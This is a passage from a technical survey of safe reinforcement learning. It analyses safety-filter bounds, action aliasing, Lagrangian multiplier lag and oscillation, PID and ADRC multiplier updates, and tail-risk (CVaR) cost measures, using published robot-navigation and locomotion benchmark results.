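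The bound uses two probabilities. One is δ, which here means the chance that a prediction is wrong by more than the allowed margin, and has nothing to do with the trust region. The other is ε, the chance that the safe set is empty. The cost of a step is at most 1. When a certified action exists, the expected cost is at most δ, and when none exists, the proof assumes the worst and counts the full cost of 1. The expected cost per step is therefore at most

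δ(1 − ε) + ε = δ + ε(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.145. Over a 1,000-step episode it would allow a cost of 145, nearly six times the usual limit of 25.

Most of that comes from the empty sets. Even with perfect predictions (δ = 0), the bound would still be 0.1. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2% in their experiments. The bound would then guarantee a cost of 25 per episode only if ε were about 0.005 or less, which means the shield could have no certified action on only about five steps in a thousand.

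The designer also cannot simply make δ as small as possible, because a smaller δ requires a wider margin for error. Fewer actions then pass the test, which tends to increase ε.

In the proof, ε refers to actions that the learned model can certify. The set is sometimes empty even though a safe action exists, because the model is too uncertain to approve it. The theorem also doesn't specify the value of ε, and if ε were 1, the bound would be 1 and would restrict nothing. Using the bound therefore requires estimating ε for the policy and environment in question, and the logs need to record empty sets to make this possible. Counting how often the shield runs its full check isn't enough, because the check may still find a safe action. Kwon and colleagues report a rate of 15.5% for the Point robot's goal task, but the shield may have found a safe action on many of those steps.

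### Action aliasing

A projection can also interfere with learning even when every executed action is safe. Suppose the Point robot is near a hazard and the filter limits its drive control to 0.2 but lets it turn freely. If the policy proposes a drive of 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0 with the same amount of turning, the robot executes 0.2 each time, ends up in the same place and gets the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues use the term "action aliasing" for this mapping of many proposed actions to one executed action. The outcome doesn't show which proposal was better.

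The effect on learning depends on where the designer puts the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm receives only the proposal and the result. Its critic should assign the same value to every drive setting from 0.2 upwards. If the best setting is actually 0.1, a policy that proposes 0.6 gets no signal to slow down.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions and can learn that 0.1 is better than 0.2. But the policy has to learn through the projection, and a small change in the proposed drive doesn't change the executed drive, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The robot can still learn how to turn, because the filter lets changes in turning through.

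Training the critic on proposed actions is valid in the first arrangement, although it was a mistake in Bista's table. The critic learns what happens when the policy proposes an action and the filter intervenes, so its values are correct as long as the filter stays in place. They become dangerous if someone removes the filter or if the filter fails to find a solution.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same for both arrangements. The updates are also identical for algorithms with random policies and critics that evaluate states instead of actions. Differences appear with deterministic policies, which they tested using the TD3 algorithm on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use.

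Without any remedy, putting the filter in the environment gave clearly better returns on three of the four tasks, while putting it in the policy did slightly better on the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. One likely reason is that the zero gradient is always present when the filter is in the policy, whereas with the filter in the environment, the critic's flat region is perfectly flat only if the critic is perfect. An imperfect critic may have a slope there that happens to help.

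The usual remedy is to penalise the policy in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Krasowski and colleagues had already found that penalising interventions gave the best results for both replacement and projection. Markgraf and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty with the filter in the policy. One adds the distance directly to the training loss, and the other trains a second critic to predict future penalties. Both improved returns on all four tasks. On each task, at least one of them matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment and its own penalty.

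A designer should therefore probably choose the filter's position and a remedy together. The comparison calls for caution, however, because the main results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and on the pendulum a large weight could badly damage the environment version. The comparison is also about reward, and since the filter was in place throughout, the experiments do not measure how dangerous the policies would be without it.

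### The projection residual

The distance in that penalty is useful for diagnosis as well as for training. The projection residual at step t can be defined as

r_t = ‖u_t − v_t‖

where u_t is the proposed action and v_t is the nearest safe action that the filter finds. It is zero if the filter leaves the proposal alone. The name is a working label, not an established term. If the controls have different units, such as acceleration and turning rate, the designer needs to rescale them first, or the one with the larger numbers will dominate.

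A log should also record whether the filter found a solution. If it did not, there is no nearest safe action and so no residual. Software that enters a zero in that case will make the most serious failures look like steps where nothing went wrong.

| Filter found a solution? | Residual | Hazard contact? | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Zero | Yes | Why the filter approved the proposal |
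| Yes | Above zero | Yes | Why the substitute action was unsafe |
| No | Undefined | Yes or no | How the robot reached that state, and what the backup did |
| Yes | Large, or growing during training | No | Whether aliasing has stopped the policy learning |

The robot with worn tyres belongs in the first row. Its filter approved the action that led to the hazard, so the residual on that step was zero. An engineer who searched the logs for large residuals would miss the failure.

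The average residual can also mislead. A filter that adjusts the action by 0.01 on each of 100 steps has the same average as one that adjusts it by 1.0 on a single step out of 100. In the first case, the robot may only be touching a cautious boundary, while in the second it was about to do something drastic. Reporting both the share of steps with an intervention and the largest residual would distinguish the two cases.

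## Missing the cost limit

A policy can exceed its cost limit even when the algorithm uses no projection. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, has no safety filter and doesn't search for the nearest safe policy. It trains on reward minus λ times cost, so the policy's final cost depends on λ. If λ is too small when training stops, the result is a threshold miss. If λ is too large, the robot avoids hazards it could have crossed within the limit, and earns less reward. Both errors can come from the way the algorithm adjusts λ.

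### A multiplier that arrives late

With η for the step size, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where J_C is the average cost of the latest batch of episodes. Suppose the Point robot spends 60 steps per episode in hazards, the limit is 25 and λ starts at zero. Suppose also that driving round the hazards only becomes worthwhile once λ reaches 2. With η = 0.01, each update adds 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, so λ is 1.75 after five updates and 2.10 after six. The formula has worked as intended, and the policy has been over its limit in all six batches.

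The cost will not drop to 25 the moment λ passes 2, because the policy needs time to learn the detours. The example might continue like this:

| Update | Average cost of the batch | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 2.10 |
| 7 | 50 | 2.35 |
| 8 | 40 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 30 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.50 |
| 11 | 10 | 2.35 |
| 12 | 5 | 2.15 |
| 13 | 5 | 1.95 |

λ is a running total of past gaps between cost and limit. It therefore keeps rising for as long as the cost is above 25, even while the cost is falling quickly, and it peaks just before the cost crosses the limit. By then λ is 2.55, although 2 would be enough. The surplus pushes the cost down to 5, and the robot gives up goals to keep clear of hazards it could afford to touch. Once λ falls below 2, shortcuts pay again, the cost climbs and the cycle restarts. *CSPO* calls the delay "dual lag", after the mathematical name for λ, the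 dual variable.

λ can rise much faster than it can fall. Cost cannot go below zero, so λ can fall by at most ηd per update, which is 0.25 here. If a robot spent a whole 1,000-step episode in a hazard, λ would rise by 9.75 in one update. With a limit of 5, λ could fall by at most 0.05 per update, so removing a surplus of 0.55 would take at least eleven updates. A tight limit can therefore make the cautious phase last much longer.

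### Why the swings persist

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the oscillation to a property that Platt and Barr described in 1987. A simplified model shows it. Let e = J_C − d be the gap, let λ* be the value of λ that would hold the cost at the limit, and suppose the cost falls at a rate proportional to the surplus in λ. Then, with a prime for the rate of change,

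e′ = −k(λ − λ*) and λ′ = ηe, which together give e″ = −kηe

This is the equation of a pendulum without friction, which swings forever. A larger η makes the swings faster, but changing η does not stop them. In real training the swings often shrink, because a policy trained with a fixed λ tends to settle down, which acts like friction. If training stops before the swings die out, the final cost depends partly on when it stopped.

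A run whose cost does not swing can still finish over its limit. Allowing more cost usually allows more reward, so the best permitted policy tends to lie exactly on the limit, and the update steers toward it. Small errors then leave some runs just above the limit and some just below. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the plain multiplier update that Spoor and colleagues tested averaged a cost of 25.52 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56. That average is a threshold miss by the definition used here, though a much smaller one than that of a policy stuck at 60.

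CPO can produce a similar cost curve through its infeasible updates, without any multiplier lag.

### Adding friction

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the plain update as an integral controller, a device that responds only to the accumulated error. Control engineers have long known that such controllers react late and overshoot. The PID multiplier, which Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds two more terms:

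λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δ)

Here Σe is the accumulated gap and Δ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants K are called gains.

The proportional term responds to the present gap. With K_P = 0.05, a gap of 35 immediately adds 1.75 to λ, and that amount disappears as the gap closes. In the pendulum model, the equation becomes e″ = −kK_P e′ − kK_I e, where the new term, −kK_P e′, acts as friction. The derivative term can act before the cost reaches the limit. If K_D = 0.1 and the cost rises from 15 to 22 in one update, the term adds 0.7 while the policy is still within the limit. It also responds to rises that are only noise, which is one reason engineers keep this gain small or smooth the signal first.

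Results with PID depend heavily on the gains and other experimental settings. On the Point robot's goal task with a limit of 25, *CSPO* reports a reward of 6.36 and a cost of 25.1 for the PID version of PPO, while Spoor and colleagues report a reward of 24.73 and a cost of 30.84. The first result suggests that PID keeps the cost close to the limit but performs the task poorly, and the second suggests nearly the opposite. The experiments differed in training length (10 million steps against 35 million) and network size. Spoor and colleagues also used very small gains, with a K_P of 0.0001, a thousandth of the value Zhang and colleagues used for their own PID baseline.

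### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang and colleagues replace PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from the 1990s for controlling systems that are hard to model accurately.

First, the controller aims at a moving target r, which starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. For a policy that starts at a steady cost of 60 with d = 25,

r(t) = 25 + 35(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t)

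where c_r sets the speed. With c_r = 0.1 and time counted in updates, the target is about 51 after ten updates, 39 after twenty and 26 after fifty. The method therefore tolerates some early violation on purpose, to avoid the abrupt rise in λ that later turns into a surplus.

Second, an observer estimates the disturbance, meaning everything that moves the cost apart from λ itself, such as changes in the policy and sampling noise. It does this by comparing how the cost has moved with how λ should have moved it. The controller then adds the estimate f̂ to the multiplier:

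λ = k_p(J_C − r) + k_d(J_C′ − r′) + f̂ − r″

Zhang and colleagues substitute the observer's equations into this formula and get a PID controller around the moving target, apart from the r″ term. Its gains are K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_I = ωk_p and K_D = k_d + ω, where ω is the observer's speed. The designer chooses k_p and k_d, and the algorithm sets ω from recent cost data.

The experiments covered three simulated robots on four tasks, with four underlying learning algorithms, five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The violation rates below are for PPO and cover all training episodes, so they describe behavior during training more than the behavior of the final policy.

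| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

In CarButton, a wheeled robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving obstacles and the wrong buttons. ADRC cut the average training cost from 84.05 to 34.20, a large improvement but still above the limit. PID did worse than the plain update on two of the four tasks.

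The choice of learning algorithm could matter more than how the multiplier is updated. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse stored experience, about 99% of CarButton episodes exceeded the cost limit under all three ways of updating it. A better-timed penalty will not help much if the policy or its critics respond poorly to the penalty.

On RacecarGoal, the violation rate of Zhang and colleagues' method rose from 33.1% to 65.4% when they removed the moving target and to 54.1% when they removed the observer's gain, compared with 79.3% for PID. Both parts seem to matter, and the moving target seems to matter more. However, some of the advantage over PID could come from stronger gains. The PID baseline used 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 for the proportional, integral and derivative terms. At ω = 1, the ADRC formula gives 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01, so its derivative gain is about a hundred times larger.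 A PID controller with those gains would be the natural comparison.

ADRC also needs some tuning, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid tuning. On RacecarGoal, lowering k_p from 1 to 0.01 cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 20.4%. All the values they tried beat PID.

The paper's tables contain at least one mistake. The same DDPG, TD3 and TRPO figures appear under CarPush in one table and under CarGoal in another, and the plain and PID rows are swapped for DDPG and TD3. The CarButton figures agree wherever they appear.

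A smaller test compared finished policies on a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. With PPO, 28.0% of episodes exceeded the cost limit under PID and 14.2% under ADRC, for almost the same reward. The average costs, 22.44 and 16.77, were both below the limit, so neither policy was a threshold miss. Much of ADRC's advantage came from settling further below the limit.

### A correction that switches off

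CSPO, the algorithm that *CSPO* introduces, keeps the plain multiplier and adds a second penalty that applies only while the policy is over its limit. During a violation, the policy trains as if the multiplier were

λ + α·max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

where g is the predicted gap between cost and limit, and ‖∇g‖ measures how strongly g responds to a small change in the policy's parameters. The constant α is the fraction of the gap that the correction aims to remove.

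Suppose the gap g is 10 and α is 0.3. If the constraint is flat, with a gradient of length 2, the extra weight is 0.3 × 10 / 2² = 0.75. If the constraint is steep, with a gradient of length 10, the extra weight is 0.3 × 10 / 10² = 0.03. To a first approximation, a gradient step of size 1 would reduce the gap by 3 in both cases. A fixed penalty would be too weak for the flat constraint or would overshoot on the steep one.

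The correction takes effect immediately, without the six updates λ needs to build up. It vanishes when the policy is back within the limit, so it adds no surplus of its own. The paper proves that the extra term does not change which policies satisfy the conditions for a solution to the original problem, because the term is zero for every permitted policy. In practice, the correction depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, and that estimate can be noisy when costs are rare.

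*CSPO* measures recovery as well as final cost. An epoch in these experiments is 20,000 training steps, or twenty full-length episodes.

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs whose average cost is over the limit, ignoring the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation tracks how much reward the policy keeps during the recovery.

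Violation frequency and average time to safety are more useful together than alone. In a run of 500 epochs, the last 350 count towards violation frequency. A policy that goes over the limit 70 times in those epochs, for one epoch each time, has a frequency of 20%, and so does one that goes over once and stays there for 70 epochs. The average time to safety is 1 epoch in the first case and 70 in the second. The first pattern looks like noise around the limit, while the second suggests a multiplier that is slow to respond. A run that never recovers has no time to safety, so anyone who reports this measure also needs a rule for such runs. Both measures use epoch averages, which can hide a wide spread of cost across episodes.

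CSPO recovered more slowly where the constraint was steep, taking 5.25 epochs against 3.63 on the Ant robot, 6.17 against 2.33 on Humanoid and 7.45 against 4.19 on HalfCheetah. This fits its design, which makes smaller corrections in steep regions to avoid overshooting. The policy kept about 99% or more of its reward in every case. Ranking methods by recovery time alone would penalize CSPO for these smaller corrections.

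CSPO's final average cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four, though by less than 2 on three of them. Since CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian when α is zero, the difference is good evidence that the correction works. However, each task had only five seeds, and α was tuned to the type of task, with 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. CSPO also stayed too far below the limit on at least one task. On HalfCheetah, it settled at a cost of 15.5 and a reward of 2,008, while the PID version of PPO reached a reward of 2,798 at a cost of 24.2.

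### How much a limit restricts

All these remedies are meant to bring cost to a given limit. Spoor and colleagues asked how much reward is available at each limit, and whether the best way of setting λ depends on that amount.

They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot. In the other four, a simulated walking or running robot must move forward quickly without breaking a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. They then plotted average reward against average cost at the end of training to get an empirical frontier, which approximates the highest reward PPO could reach at each level of cost.

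The slope of the frontier shows what a limit costs. Where it is steep, a slightly tighter limit loses a lot of reward. Where it is flat, the same tightening is almost free. The shapes varied a great deal:

- On PointCircle1, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it.
- On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant.
- On Hopper, the frontier is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again.

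A limit of 25 is therefore just inside the flat part on PointCircle1 and at a bend on Hopper. On PointGoal1, the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 10 gave a reward of 5.80, and the one chosen for a limit of 25 gave 23.80.

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting λ: the best fixed value read from the frontier, the plain update and a PID update. They tested each at two cost limits per task and scaled the gradients so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal weight. The next table gives the fixed values and, for each limit, the method with the highest average reward among those whose average cost was within the limit.

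| Task | Limits | Best fixed λ at each limit | Winner at the tighter limit | Winner at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 and 25 | 1.07 and 0.80 | Fixed | PID |
| PointGoal1 | 10 and 25 | 4.67 and 2.31 | Plain | None met it |
| PointButton1 | 10 and 25 | 7.95 and 4.33 | Plain | PID |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 25 | 2.24 and 0.73 | Plain | PID |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1.11 and 0.07 | Plain | PID |
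| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 1.19 and 0.53 | Plain | Plain |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 1.70 and 0.79 | PID | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 1.28 and 0.61 | PID | Plain |

The plain update won seven of the sixteen comparisons, PID won six, and the fixed value won two. Walker2d was the only task where the same method won at both limits. On the navigation tasks, PID would look better in a benchmark that tested only at a cost limit of 25, and the plain update would look better in one that tested only at 10.

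Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the changing slope of the frontier. A plausible mechanism from control engineering is that a controller's gains suit a system that responds with a certain strength. If raising λ by 0.1 lowers the cost by 2 near one limit and by 20 near another, gains that correct too slowly near the first may overcorrect near the second. The right λ also differs between tasks, so a multiplier that starts at 1 has to change more on PointButton1 than on PointCircle1.

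In at least one case, PID may have missed the limit because training ended before λ had risen far enough. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, it ended at a cost of 27.47. Under the published formula with an integral gain of 0.0001, a gap of that size raises λ by less than 0.002 per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates in a run. Starting from 1, λ would reach about 4, short of the 4.67 that worked as a fixed value. Larger gains might have prevented this miss, but Spoor and colleagues tested only one set, with no derivative term, which they list as a limitation.

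The winners are also less certain than they appear in the table. On PointButton1 with a cost limit of 25, PID won with an average cost of 24.85, while the plain update failed with 26.73. The standard deviations were 8.39 and 2.30, respectively, so ten runs are too few to reliably separate the two averages. Someone deploying a single trained policy might prefer the plain update because its final costs varied less between runs.

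Even the best fixed λ is a poor way to hit a cost limit. On PointCircle1 it gave a cost of 4.75 when the limit was 25, and on Ant it gave 506 when the limit was 400, with a standard deviation of 296. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to the smoothing of their frontiers. Another reason is probably that, where a frontier is nearly straight, policies with very different costs have almost the same score for reward minus λ times cost, so small differences between seeds determine which policy a run ends with. A multiplier that responds to measured cost can correct for this.

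Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or more cost limits, including one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. For PointGoal1 they suggest 15 and 40. The frontiers were obtained with PPO and depend on the algorithm as well as the task, since a preliminary test with SAC gave a different curve on PointCircle1.

### Aiming lower

Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility that a designer whose policies keep landing slightly over the limit could train them with a stricter one. An older experiment suggests that this works only for some methods. In *AutoCost*, a paper about searching automatically for better cost functions, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) set the limit below zero, which no policy can satisfy because cost is never negative. CPO's violations fell to almost zero and its reward dropped, while PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed.

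The two update rules may explain this. When the limit is zero, CPO treats a batch with no hazard contact as compliant and goes back to optimizing reward. When the limit is below zero, every batch exceeds it, so CPO's updates always aim to reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier already cannot fall at a limit of zero, because cost minus the limit is never negative, and a lower limit only makes the multiplier rise faster. Lowering the limit would not remove whatever kept PPO-Lagrangian's cost above zero, such as a poor cost critic or a policy that had stopped exploring.

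This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and the experiment did not test it. The result does show that two methods can have similar cost curves for different reasons. Tightening the limit corrected the miss in CPO but not in PPO-Lagrangian, and no one could have predicted from the curves alone which method would benefit.

### Starting the penalty early

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the value of λ that would be ideal for the current policy if that policy stayed fixed. Under the standard formula, this value jumps at the cost limit. With λ capped at 10 and a limit of 25, the ideal λ is 0 for a cost of 24.9 and 10 for a cost of 25.1. Engineers call this bang-bang control, as in a thermostat that turns the heating fully on or off. The plain update avoids the jump by moving λ towards the extremes in small steps,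 which causes the lag.

Adding a term λ²/(2β) to the formula smooths the jump. The ideal value of λ becomes β(J_C − d) when the policy is over the limit and zero otherwise, which is proportional control. A well-known weakness of proportional control is that λ stays positive only while the policy is over the limit. With β = 0.1, holding λ at 2 requires a gap of 20, so under a limit of 25, a policy that needs a multiplier of 2 would settle at a cost of 45.

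Structural Dual Adaptation gets round this by starting the penalty before the policy reaches the limit. It adds a second cost to the average, one that gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty, and compares the sum with d. If every episode has the same cost C, the rule comes down to

λ = β(2C − d)

while λ is between zero and its cap. The penalty then begins at half the limit, 12.5. With β = 0.1, λ is already 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. A policy that needs a multiplier of 2 would settle at 22.5, slightly inside its limit. In real batches costs vary, and the penalty starts earlier if the most rewarding episodes are also the most costly ones.

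Yu and colleagues compared the new method with PPO-Lagrangian over complete training runs on two robots, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit in 38.7% of updates and the new method in 6.7%. On Walker2d, the shares were 41.7% and 13.0%. The new method's average change in the multiplier λ per update was about ten times larger than PPO-Lagrangian's, which suggests that large changes in λ do little harm if they come at the right time. A smooth multiplier curve is therefore weak evidence that a method is controlling cost well.

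Starting the penalty early explains only part of the gain on Ant. A version that started it at a fixed threshold of half the cost limit, and responded identically to episodes of equal cost, still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates. The two methods' final policies on Ant differed much less than their training records did. PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 3,206 at a cost of 22.46, and the new method reached 3,200 at 19.73.

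Yu and colleagues prove that the method finds the exact optimum only if β matches the multiplier that the task requires, which nobody knows beforehand. In the equal-cost example, a task that requires λ = 2 at a limit of 25 needs β = 0.08. If a task requires λ = 4 and β is 0.1, the cost would settle at 32.5, a threshold miss without lag or oscillation. The method thus requires choosing β instead of a step size. On Ant, final costs stayed below 25 for every β that Yu and colleagues tried.

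They also tested it on HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through a simulated camera. It was the only method in the comparison whose average cost was within the budget in all 18 settings. In the hardest version of one task, Armament Burden, its average cost was 2.85 against a budget of 50, and its reward of 2.87 was the highest of any method within the budget. Human players had a cost of 31.40 and earned 9.00. The agent may have lacked the skill to earn more reward by using more of the budget, or the early penalty may have stopped it from learning how. The final cost would be the same in either case, but retraining with a weaker penalty would help to distinguish these explanations.

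## Violations that average cost hides

The multiplier methods in the previous section all compare the limit with an average, so even a well-tuned one can produce a policy with some very bad episodes. Suppose two policies each run the Point robot for ten episodes of PointGoal1 with a limit of 25. One spends 24 steps in hazards in every episode. The other spends 10 steps in hazards in nine episodes and 150 in the tenth. Both average 24 and meet the expected-cost limit. The plain multiplier update is also the same for both, because it uses only the gap between the average and the limit, which is −1 for each policy.

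### Rate, excess and tail

Other measures do distinguish them. If C is the total cost of an episode:

- The violation rate is the share of episodes in which C is greater than d.
- The excess cost is the average of max(0, C − d), so an episode within the limit counts as zero.
- The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes.

To define CVaR exactly, let q(u) be the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. Then

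CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, taken from u = 1 − α to u = 1

With 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, the usual estimate is the mean cost of the ten episodes with the highest cost. The table also includes a borderline policy, which slightly exceeds the limit in nearly every episode.

| Policy | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: ten episodes at 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
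| Lopsided: nine at 10, one at 150 | 24 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 150 |
| Borderline: nine at 26, one at 0 | 23.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 26 |

The borderline policy has by far the highest violation rate, but its excess cost is small because its violating episodes exceed the limit by only 1 on average. Excess cost is the violation rate multiplied by the average overshoot of the violating episodes, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the borderline policy and 0.1 × 125 = 12.5 for the lopsided one.

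CVaR is never lower than the mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves this by splitting N episodes into the worst k, the tail, and the rest, the body:

CVaR − mean = (1 − k/N) × (tail mean − body mean)

For the lopsided policy, the difference is 0.9 × (150 − 10) = 126. This result is the paper's justification for a multiplier that responds to CVaR. The lopsided policy would then have a gap of +125 instead of −1, so λ would rise.

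A policy whose CVaR is within the limit therefore also has its mean within the limit, but a mean within the limit guarantees very little about CVaR. Because costs are never negative, CVaR_0.1 can be up to ten times the mean, so a policy that averages 25 may average 250 in its worst tenth of episodes. Papers must also report α with any CVaR figure, because the choice of α changes the result. The lopsided policy's CVaR_0.5, the mean of its worst five episodes, is only 38.

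### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR_0.1 is no higher than the budget. Reporting only mean cost would miss policies that meet the budget on average but aren't tail-safe. To look for such policies, they took the final policy from each training run, switched off the randomness in its actions, and ran it for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. The budget was 25.

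They tested five standard algorithms, all designed to limit expected cost. The five include SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and FOCOPS, which constrains policy updates as CPO does. The figures are averages over training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
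| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

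None of these nine results is tail-safe, and costs in the worst 10% of episodes are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO on PointGoal1 is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its worst 10% of episodes account for about 73% of its total cost, and the rest average less than 6. The other eight results also exceed the budget on average, so reporting average cost would have been enough to show that they were unsafe.

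A later experiment on PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box to a goal, is more extreme. One method had a reported mean cost of 20 and a CVaR_0.1 (the mean over the worst tenth of episodes) of 204. Those episodes alone add 20.4 to the overall mean, so the true mean must be slightly above 20, and almost all of the cost must come from them.

That policy's reward was about zero, and CPO's on PointGoal1 was 2.9, against about 25 for the best methods. The navigation results therefore do not include a policy that performs its task well, meets the budget on average and fails in the tail. Training length may be part of the reason. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, while Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million and got the plain multiplier's cost to within 1 of the limit on PointGoal1. Longer training might lower the averages in the table, but these runs do not show how much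 of the tail would remain.

### Four ways of tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to reduce the tail directly. They made 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, each with a single seed, using four families of constraint:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. The policy pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and tries to reduce the predicted violation everywhere else.
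- Budget as state (4 runs) tells the policy what fraction of the budget remains, and replaces the task reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) updates λ from the ten most recent training episodes, using either their CVaR_0.1 or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 points of the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty on the highest ones.

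All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, reward fell towards zero while CVaR_0.1 stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1, and often rose. On PointButton1, CVaR_0.1 stayed between 200 and 420. Settings that kept a high reward had a multiplier close to zero and an average cost far over the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, so no penalty can discourage entering them without also discouraging the task. This would explain the loss of reward, but not why the tail remained. A robot that starts outside the hazards and stays still has no cost, so the task presumably has a tail-safe policy, although a useless one, and the runs that lost their reward didn't find even that policy. Some of the training signals were also very noisy. With ten episodes, for example, CVaR_0.1 is the cost of the worst episode.

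### Where the tail came under control

The results were much better on the locomotion tasks, which limit the robot's speed. For these, Tetteh and Fleming adapted a method they call OQ-SAC. It combines a quantile critic with a fixed multiplier, and during training it shifts actions towards those that might have high reward and low cost.

On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a CVaR_0.1 of 0 and a reward of 2,868, while SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR_0.1 of 597. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d. None of the three methods in the comparison, OQ-SAC and two multiplier methods, was tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks.

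The new method doesn't seem to be the reason for the success. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised mean cost instead of the tail was also tail-safe on every seed, as was a version without the nudge. Unmodified SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, it became tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a cost limit of 10 but still judged it against 25, though its reward was 1,693 and they tried only one seed.

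A method designed for the tail can also fail because it assumes the wrong shape for the tail. One version of WCSAC, an older algorithm, treats future cost as normally distributed and estimates CVaR_0.1 as the mean plus about 1.755 standard deviations. For the lopsided policy, whose standard deviation is 42, this formula gives 98 instead of 150. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but averaged 179.8 on Hopper.

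According to one proposal, a method can control the tail of the cost distribution without losing reward when its policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC stayed within the cost budget in all 200 test episodes, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but they made up only 7% of the total.

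This describes the results reasonably well, but the explanation is uncertain because the tasks on which some method controlled the tail were all locomotion tasks, and the rest were all navigation tasks. The two kinds differ in other ways. For instance, a running robot incurs cost only through its own speed and doesn't face a new arrangement of obstacles each time.

To separate these factors, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed and the same multiplier throughout:

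| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

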